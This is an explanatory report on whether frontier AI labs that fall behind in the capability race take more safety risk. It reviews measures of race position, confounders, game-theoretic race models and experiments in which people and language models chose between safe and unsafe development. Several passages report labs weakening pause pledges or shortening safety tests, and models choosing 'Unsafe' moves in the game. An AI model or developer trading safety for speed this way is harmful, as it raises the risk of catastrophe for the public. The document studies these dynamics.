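# Measuring Race Position to Test Whether Lagging AI Developers Take More Safety Risk

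## What does it mean to test whether labs that are behind take more risk?

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they compete to release the best one. People who study this competition often call it a race, and many of them believe that a company that falls behind will cut corners on safety to catch up. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and building safeguards against misuse take time, so a company that skips some of this work can release sooner. To find out whether companies actually behave this way, researchers need a measure of who is behind, a measure of how much risk each company accepts, and a way to separate the effect of being behind from the effects of other differences between companies.

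A few terms make the question more exact. A lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains general-purpose models at or near the best current level. The frontier is the best capability of any released model at a given date. A lab's race position is where it stands relative to its rivals, which people express as a rank, as a gap in points on some scale, or as a lag in months. Safety risk-taking means accepting more risk of harm in order to move faster, for example by shortening tests or releasing with weaker safeguards. The hypothesis is then:

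*When a lab's race position worsens, its safety risk-taking rises, other things equal.*

Data could contradict the claim that labs that are behind take more risk, but only after someone decides what to measure. Social scientists call turning an idea into something measurable operationalization. For example, a doctor who wants to know how fit a patient is might time a five-kilometre run. The time is easy to record, but a strong swimmer with a bad knee would look unfit.

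Risk-taking is hard to measure. In July 2026 xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded, released its model Grok 4.5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* relays an argument by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that xAI may have broken California law by publishing no transparency reports with the model. The newsletter judged Grok 4.5 to be months behind the frontier, so this looks like a lagging lab taking a safety shortcut. But OpenAI was at or near the frontier in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that its employees did not have enough time to complete tests properly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* repeats that account. One example on each side is too little evidence to show whether lagging labs take more risk, and there is no established way to compare a missing report with a hurried test.

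### The labs

Most of the evidence comes from the nine labs that a panel of seven experts graded for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Lab | Main funding | Founded | Standing, late 2026 (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own revenue and investors; public company since November 2026 | 2021, by Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | 65 |
| OpenAI | Own revenue and investors, including Microsoft | 2015, by Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | 62 |
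| Google DeepMind | Google, mostly from advertising | 2010, by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Google bought it in 2014 | 60 |
| Meta | Meta's advertising business | 2013, as a research lab under Yann LeCun; rebuilt in 2025 under Alexandr Wang | 50 or less (October) |
| xAI | SpaceX | 2023, by Elon Musk and others | 50 or less (October) |
| Alibaba | Alibaba's retail and cloud businesses | 1999, by Jack Ma and partners; Qwen models since 2023 | 50 or less (October) |
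| DeepSeek | Grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | 2023, by Liang Wenfeng | 32 (October) |
| Z.ai | Investors; public company since January 2026 | 2019, by researchers from Tsinghua University | 32 (October) |
| Mistral | Investors, including the chip-equipment maker ASML | 2023, by Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix | 32 or less for downloadable models (October) |

The points come from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis computes from nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the index's fifth version on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next with 50, so 50 is the ceiling for Meta, xAI and Alibaba. The scores in the top three rows are newer. Anthropic's 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's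 latest model scored 62, five points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and by then Google had reached 60 with a new model.

A ten-point climb in three weeks shows why "leader" and "laggard" shouldn't be treated as fixed types. xAI is an even clearer example. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed the lab level with OpenAI in August, behind only Anthropic, on an older version of the index. By late October, no xAI model was in the top six. The order at the top also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI first on a benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, law and biology.

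xAI's corporate history needs a note, because it matters later. The lab merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Most writing on AI safety still says xAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Anthropic followed in November and OpenAI plans to do so in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Funding, in other words, changes over time just as position does, and sometimes in the same months.

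### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that lagging labs are dangerous may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who say that labs that are behind take more risk may mean that, at a given date, laggards are less safe than leaders. This is roughly true of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the first three places, in that order, both on the Intelligence Index and in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. The three labs with failing safety grades are xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and none of them was a leader in the autumn. The match is looser than it seems, since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and xAI caught up with OpenAI that August. The comparison also doesn't show why laggards are less safe.

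People who say that lagging labs take more risk may mean that falling behind makes a given lab less safe. This is the actual hypothesis, and testing it means comparing a lab with its own past. Between the institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, xAI dropped from fourth to seventh on safety while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Neither lab led the race in those months, yet their safety ranks moved in opposite directions. This contrast is weaker than it looks because ranks are not independent. When xAI fell below Meta, Meta gained a place without having to change anything.

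Or they may mean that close races make everyone less safe, including the leader. The best example is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach agreed danger lines. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of them made the pledge conditional on what competitors do. Three of the four are the leading labs. A study that only compared leaders with laggards would miss this, because a change that affects every lab equally doesn't alter the differences between them.

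One equation holds all three claims. For lab *i* at time *t*:

risk(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b* × behind(*i*, *t*) + *c* × closeness(*t*) + *d* × other factors(*i*, *t*) + error

Here *a*(*i*) is the amount of risk the lab takes whatever its position. The extra risk it takes for each additional month behind is *b*, so the hypothesis is that *b* is greater than zero. The extra risk that every lab takes as the race tightens is *c*. The claim that laggards are less safe is about the raw difference in risk between the labs behind and the labs in front, which combines *a*, *b* and *d*.

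A single snapshot can make a lasting difference between labs look like an effect of position. Suppose lab A leads and scores 2 out of 10 for risk, while lab B is six months behind and scores 5. An analyst who saw only these scores and positions would conclude that each month behind adds half a point of risk. A year later, the labs have swapped places but kept their scores, so the same calculation gives minus half a point per month. Position has no effect in this example, and B takes more risk than A whether it is ahead or behind.

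Now suppose instead that B stays second but narrows the gap from six months to one, and the closer race raises both labs' risk by two points, to 4 for A and 7 for B. Someone who followed only B would conclude that catching up makes labs careless, the reverse of the hypothesis, when the real cause was the closeness of the race. The claims need to be kept separate because, for a lab that is catching up, the hypothesis predicts less risk and the close-race claim predicts more.

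### Rival explanations

Most of the difficulty is in holding other things equal. A confounder is a third factor that affects both of the things under study and so creates a false link between them. For example, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Three confounders could create a similar false link between a lab's position in the race and its safety.

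One factor that could affect both a lab's position and its caution is whether it is funded by a larger company's other business or by its own revenue and investors. Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a parent-funded lab. Google's advertising income buys it computing power, which improves its position. Google also has a valuable brand and a large legal department, which may make DeepMind slower to release something embarrassing. If DeepMind were both well placed and cautious, Google's backing could explain both.

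A lab's size can also affect both its position in the race and how much safety testing it does. OpenAI leads the risk-assessment part of the Future of Life Institute's index because it runs a broader set of evaluations and brings in a wider range of outside testers. That takes staff and computing power, which labs also need to build strong models. A small lab might test less because it lacks these resources, not because it is trying to catch up.

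Founding culture, the beliefs about risk and speed that founders and early staff built into a lab, is the hardest of the three to measure. Mistral came last on safety, and the institute's reviewers wrote that its leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk. Leaders who doubt that the most advanced models are dangerous may also doubt that reaching the frontier is worth the cost. The same belief would then explain both why a lab is behind and why its safeguards are light. The nine labs' cultures are also not independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI, and Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

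Researchers usually handle a confounder by comparing cases where it is the same, such as children of one age or labs of one size. Doing this with a mediator, a step through which the cause produces its effect, hides the effect. Late coffee makes people tired the next day because they sleep less, so anyone who compares only people who slept equally long will find coffee harmless. Size and funding can be mediators too. A lab that falls behind may lose staff and investors, then cut its testing because it is short of both. Comparing only labs with equal staff and money would remove this effect. Timing helps to distinguish confounders from mediators, since money a lab had before it fell behind can be a confounder, while money it lost because it fell behind is a mediator. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. For example, xAI fell from fourth to seventh on safety over a period that includes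 the month when it merged with SpaceX and its funding source changed.

Causation can also run in reverse, with safety decisions affecting a lab's position. In the summer of 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners so that others could assess its capabilities. It released the model publicly about two weeks later. That precautionary delay would make OpenAI appear about two weeks further behind on any measure of position that uses public release dates.

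This is one form of measurement error, the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Random error, such as a bathroom scale reading a kilogram too high or too low, makes every pattern in the data fainter. It is worse if the scale reads too high only for tall people, because that creates a false pattern. Measures of race position have both kinds of error. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had Opus one point ahead. A disagreement that small is mostly random error. The second kind appeared when Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in October, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, grew from 3 points to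 12. Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the choice of tests changes the measured position of a whole group of labs that also differ from the American leaders in funding and regulation.

### What depends on the answer

In mid-2026 the US government was focused on the leading labs. It had Anthropic restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* predicted that such involvement would become normal for frontier releases. This focus makes sense if the danger lies mainly in capability itself. If falling behind makes labs careless, regulators should look harder at the labs that are behind, such as xAI, which released Grok 4.5, the model with the missing reports, in the same week that GPT-5.6 reached the public. If funding is the real cause, regulators should watch share sales and mergers,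 regardless of which lab is ahead. If close races are the cause, inspecting any single lab more closely will do little, and the remedy has to be an agreement that slows several labs at once.

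## Which kind of being behind should matter, according to models of races?

A lab can be behind in several senses. Its AI models may be weak in absolute terms, its nearest rival may be far ahead or only just ahead, or it may have many rivals. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of risky technology races in which these conditions have different, sometimes opposite, effects on safety. People talk about "falling behind" as if it were one thing because the conditions often occur together.

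### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

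A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by exactly one, so one unit of capability equals the most a team can gain by skipping safety work. If dropping all precautions would gain a real lab two months, a rival one month ahead is 0.5 units ahead, and the lab could overtake it by skipping safety work. A rival six months ahead is 3 units ahead, and the lab could not catch up even if it dropped every precaution.

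Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

**Hidden positions.** Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and that any capability between 0 and a maximum *µ* is equally likely. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win. If this turns a loss to a team about as safe as itself into a win, the team gains *s* × *e*. But its AI also becomes a little more dangerous in every case where it would have won anyway.

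If safety rises in proportion to capability, so that *s* = *k* × *c*, then setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling common terms leaves:

*k* × *e* × (*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*

Solving for *k* gives the team's rule, which holds until *s* reaches its maximum of 1:

*s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

With two teams and *e* = 1, the denominator is 2. A team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. The weaker team takes more risk because it rarely wins, so it has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

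This is the closest any version of the model comes to the popular belief about laggards, but a team's safety depends on its own capability. The rule doesn't include the maximum *µ* or any rival's actual position, so if a rival pulls ahead without the team knowing, the team's safety level doesn't change.

**Public positions.** Now suppose that every team can see every other team's capability. Only the top two matter, and Δ is the gap between them. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety below *s* − Δ to win, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal:

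*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*) × *s*, which gives *s* = Δ / *e*

At that level of safety, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below Δ(1/*e* − 1), and losing is worth exactly that much to it. If the leader chose any more safety, the runner-up would reduce its own and overtake. Once the gap is as large as *e*, the leader can choose total safety without being overtaken.

With *e* = 1, if the runner-up narrows the gap from 0.9 to 0.3, the leader's safety also falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 10% to 70%.

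When positions are public, the runner-up is always less safe than the leader, but it becomes more careful as it falls further behind because it has less hope of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the runner-up's safety as (1 − *e*) times the leader's. With *e* = 0.5, a runner-up that is 0.1 behind chooses safety of 0.1, and one that is 0.4 behind chooses 0.4. Close races therefore make both less safe, and the hypothesis that falling behind makes a lab take more risk is false in this model.

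Enmity also complicates the comparison between labs. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but one lab's founders may see a rival's victory as a disaster while another's may not. At a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if *e* is 1 for both teams, but 0.6 if *e* is 0.5 for both. Founding culture could therefore affect how strongly labs react to their position, as well as how much risk they take in general.

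### Luck, and losers who cause harm

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. This result depends on the team with the highest score always winning.

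Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Writing *k*₁ and *k*₂ for the two sides' scores, they set the first side's chance of winning at:

exp(*m* *k*₁) / [exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model gives the same results for public positions as the 2013 model. As *m* shrinks towards zero, cutting corners adds almost nothing to a side's chance of winning, and both sides choose full safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, public positions were more dangerous than hidden ones only when *m* was above about 6.

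If luck matters enough, two labs that know they are level may therefore have no reason to cut corners on safety. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues point to top AI labs that publish results on capabilities but still invest significantly in safety research. This evidence is now weaker because the leading labs have since softened or dropped their pledges to pause.

The other change is that losers can also cause harm. In the 2013 model they can't, which poorly describes AI labs, since criminals can misuse a model even if it isn't the best one available. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome too, overall risk rises because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care. But if enmity is below its maximum, the weakest sides become more careful, since their precautions now matter even when they lose. With hidden positions, the riskiest competitors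 can then be those of moderately high capability. A study that looked for a steady rise in risk from the strongest lab to the weakest would miss this pattern.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how, in their model, information changes a laggard's behaviour. When positions were public, a small gap went with high risk (the space race after Sputnik) and a large gap with low risk (the many states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). When positions were hidden, a small gap went with low risk (South Africa's secret nuclear programme) and a large gap with high risk (the missile race of the 1950s). Because the cases were chosen as illustrations, they do not test the model.

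The missile race raises a problem for measuring position. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate record of the two arsenals would show the leader racing hard for no apparent reason, because American officials were responding to the position they thought they were in.

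### Laggards that are close enough to gamble

A laggard may be dangerous when it is close enough to keep competing but hasn't caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it takes the risk of deploying the unsafe version. In that case, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up.

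For a hostile pair, the laggard's risk-taking therefore rises and then falls as the gap widens. Risk is lower when the two are level, high when the laggard is behind but near enough to win by cutting corners, and low when it is far behind. A straight line fitted to this relation could slope up, slope down or be flat, depending on which labs were in the sample.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) predicts sudden jumps instead of a hump. In its model, each of two states either pauses, with no risk, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very harmful. With a larger gap, under some conditions the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. If the expected harm from catastrophe is high enough, both pause. A lab that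 behaved like this would not respond to changes in its position for a long time and then change its behavior suddenly.

In these models, a close rival can make the leader less cautious, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which a close rival can make the leader more cautious. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Danger arises only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so the follower adds no danger until it catches up with the leader.

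In one possible equilibrium, both firms race forever. In another, the follower always races, but the leader may stop and wait for it to catch up, and then both slow down. Whether the leader waits depends on what it expects the follower to do next. In one numerical example, a leader that expects its rival never to slow down keeps racing, because racing earns it 0.3448 and slowing down earns it 0.3396. If it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, it prefers to wait.

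A wider gap makes waiting less attractive to the leader. This is the reverse of the 2013 result, in which a large lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. The model also shows that haste isn't always dangerous, since the follower hurries at every gap but puts nobody at risk while it is behind. Scoring labs by how fast they release models would therefore wrongly mark the follower as reckless.

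### Races between equals

Other models leave out position and cover the effects of competition on firms that start level. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two identical firms that can either release an AI product immediately or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this setup can lead to a bad outcome. The technology has a 30% chance of being unsafe, in which case both firms' products are unsafe. Otherwise, both are safe. The whole market for safe products is worth 1 in each of two periods. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays 2.5 in liability, and the product is then off the market. Testing finds every fault, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market.

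| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Firm releases at once | 0.44 | 0.325 |

Each entry is the firm's expected profit. The firm earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release at once, even though neither is behind when it chooses. Each earns 0.325 instead of the 0.35 it would have earned if both had tested.

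In this model, a firm comes second only if it chooses to wait, and waiting lets it see whether its rival's product was safe. When testing is imprecise, this can produce the opposite problem, where each firm holds back, hoping the other will go first and reveal the risks, although both would profit if both released.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. The abstract reports results about the number of firms and the resources each firm has, but not about what happens to a firm that is behind. The results are still relevant to lab size as a rival explanation. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development,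 but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race between *N* labs with the same computing power and technology. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk by at least:

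*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how much arriving early helps a lab win the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what is at stake. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's values for three labs, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month in total. The total is 5.0% for two labs and 10.6% for four.

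In this scenario, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into making models more capable when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose other values to match it, so these figures are not forecasts. The pattern also depends on where the danger is assumed to come from. If each extra lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three labs and weaker with four or five, although total risk still rises.

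### What each model predicts

All of these models assume that competitors work out their best choice and take it, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in such a race. The table gives each model's prediction in a form that data on labs could support or contradict.

| Model | Variable that matters | Whose safety falls | Straight line? |
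|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, hidden positions | Own capability; number of rivals | Weaker labs' | Yes, up to full safety |
| Armstrong and colleagues, public positions | Gap between the top two | The leader's, as the gap closes; the runner-up's too if enmity is below 1 | Yes, until the gap equals *e* |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, public positions | Gap, and how much luck matters | Both labs', as the gap closes in a decisive race | No |
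| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Gap, and hostility | The laggard's, when it is close but not level | No, a hump |
| Roussel and colleagues | Gap, and the cost of catastrophe | Both near parity; in one region only the laggard's | No, sudden jumps |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Gap, and the frontier's distance from safety research | The leader's, when the gap is too wide for waiting to pay | No, the leader switches between racing and pausing |
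| Choi and colleagues | Advantage of releasing first | Both firms', from equal positions | No, a switch to early release |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms; resources per firm | The whole industry's | No; the effect of resources changes direction |
| Gan | Number of labs | Every lab's, through faster development | No |

Rank is not the main variable in any of these models. It matters in the 2013 model with public positions, but only to identify the top two teams. Applied to late 2026, that model would imply that Anthropic's safety depends on its three-point lead over OpenAI on the Intelligence Index. It would not predict whether Z.ai is more careful than Mistral.

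A study that recorded only rank would miss changes in the gap between labs. For example, lab A might lead lab B in both years while B goes from 0.9 units behind to 0.3. In this example, enmity is 0.5 and the safety levels come from the 2013 model.

| Year | Capability | Safety, hidden positions | Safety, public positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1.5, B 0.6 | A 1.0, B 0.4 | A 1.0, B 0.5 |
| 2 | A 1.5, B 1.2 | A 1.0, B 0.8 | A 0.6, B 0.3 |

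As B catches up, its safety doubles if positions are hidden and drops by two fifths if they are public. The ranks stay the same throughout, so a study that used only rank could not explain either change. If it compared the labs within a single year, it would find the first-place lab safer in all four cases. The correlation between leading and having good safety grades in 2026 therefore fits both versions of the model. To tell the two versions apart, a researcher would need to know how far each lab was from its nearest rival and whether the labs knew those distances.

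## What happens when people and firms fall behind in contests that can be measured cleanly?

In experiments and some sports, researchers and competitors both know exactly how far apart the competitors are. Researchers can also count the risks each competitor takes and observe hundreds or thousands of competitors instead of nine. These contests show how people and firms respond to falling behind when nobody disputes who is behind.

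### Two people in a race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a contest for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

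Playing Unsafe also earns more points each round. Two Safe players earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If the players choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6.

At the end of the race, the winner, or both players after a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything. A loser keeps their earnings no matter how often they chose Unsafe.

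This rule protects players who choose Unsafe while behind. Suppose that, in the 90% group, one player always chooses Unsafe and the other does so in every round except the first. The player who started safely trails by half a step throughout and keeps 16.6 points after nine rounds. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90% chance of losing them, so the winner keeps only 11.8 points on average, less than the loser. A lagging AI lab has no such protection, because people harmed by its model can sue it whatever its rank.

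Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk to affect how they played. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of decisions, and the gambles they picked in a separate task before the race did not predict how they played. The group with a 10% maximum risk chose Unsafe more often, at 64%, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first players behaved.

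The effect of race position comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. Searching through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance, so the effect needs a new experiment to confirm it.

### How much did position change the odds?

The analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. It uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The results are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so a result of *b* means multiplying the odds by *e* to the power *b*, where *e* is about 2.718.

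After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step ahead lowers the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296, which multiplies the odds by 0.74. Each step behind multiplies the odds by 1.34. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% of the time when one step behind.

This only just supports the paper's title. The p-value is 0.048, so if position made no difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 5% of the time. The estimate also depends on including each player's first-round choice in the regression. Without it, each step ahead lowers the log-odds by 0.238, which multiplies the odds by 0.79, and the p-value rises to 0.113, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

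The direction also depends on what has just happened. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the regression adds 0.466 to the effect of each step ahead, which turns it from negative to positive. Adding up the coefficients for each situation gives:

| Last round | Change in log-odds per step ahead | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
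| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After their own Unsafe move, players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again than players who were behind. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all situations, the effect also runs in the opposite direction from the title's claim. Each step ahead raises the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.106, or by 0.065 with the first-round choice included, though neither estimate is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The title describes what happened after rounds in which both players chose Safe, which can't have made up more than about 42% of the total, since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

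The rules of the race help explain the reversal. Everyone moves at least one step per round, so the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often. A player who leads by one step has made exactly two more Unsafe moves than the opponent. People who habitually choose Unsafe will therefore get ahead and keep choosing it, which makes leaders look reckless even if being ahead doesn't affect anyone's choices. The rules also guarantee that winners choose Unsafe more often than losers in every race that doesn't end in a tie, so finding that pattern in the data is not evidence against the hypothesis.

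A lasting habit that affects both position and risk-taking is a confounder, much like a lab's founding culture. Controlling for the first-round choice roughly adjusts for habit, because players make that choice before anyone is ahead or behind. The estimated effect of being behind gets stronger with this control, as expected if habit had masked part of the effect. But a single choice is a poor measure of habit, and the regression has no separate baseline for each player.

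The opponent's last move predicted a player's next move better than position did. When the two players were level and a player had just moved Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would move Unsafe next by 1.83 (p = 0.002). This looks like imitation, but it could also be alarm at losing ground, because an opponent's Unsafe move always leaves the player half a step worse off than a Safe move would. The same ambiguity arises when AI labs make their safety pledges conditional on what competitors do, since a lab that drops a pledge after a rival does may be copying the rival or trying not to fall behind.

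### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each round, a model received a text description of the state of the race and the last moves, and replied with its choice. A program kept score. The two-player comparison used 60 records of play from each of seven models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 340 records from the human experiment.

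Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human figure at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People also varied more among themselves than most of the models did. An algorithm sorted the records into eleven groups with similar sequences of moves and positions. People's records appeared in all eleven groups, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

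The models also differed in how much position influenced their choices. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each player type and measured how much each piece of information helped predict the next move. For people, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players carried 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the opponent's last move carried 4% and the gap 44%. Claude Opus 5 based almost all its choices on the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe when it was 10% and Safe when it was 90%, and the gap carried no weight.

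With three to five players, the researchers could compare leaders, players in last place and those in between. All the players in a race were copies of one model. In some races, the researchers also added a sentence that described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe choices was:

| Description of the executive | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
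|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Fond of risk | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

Given no description, the model took more risk when it was behind, as the hypothesis predicts. Given a description of a moderate or risk-loving executive, it took more risk when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably occurred because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, which was also a problem in the human data. GPT-5.4-nano barely reacted to position. With no description, it chose Unsafe 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last.

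The descriptions affected choices far more than position did. Across the models that played with all six levels of description, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. When a fixed trait matters this much, a comparison between competitors mostly measures the trait, so it is easy to miss a modest effect of position or get its direction wrong.

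It isn't clear that the models followed the race well enough to react to their position in it. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They also had it play with the choices labelled P and Q instead of Safe and Unsafe. Retelling the same game as a different story changed the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but had no effect when Q did. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how position affects a competitor that understands its position, and it gives no evidence about how the companies that train these models behave.

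### Disk-drive makers

Firms have more staff, more money and more at stake than people who earn a few pounds online. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied makers of computer disk drives, who competed to store more data in the same space. Lerner measured each firm's position relative to the technological leader and whether the firm innovated. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more.

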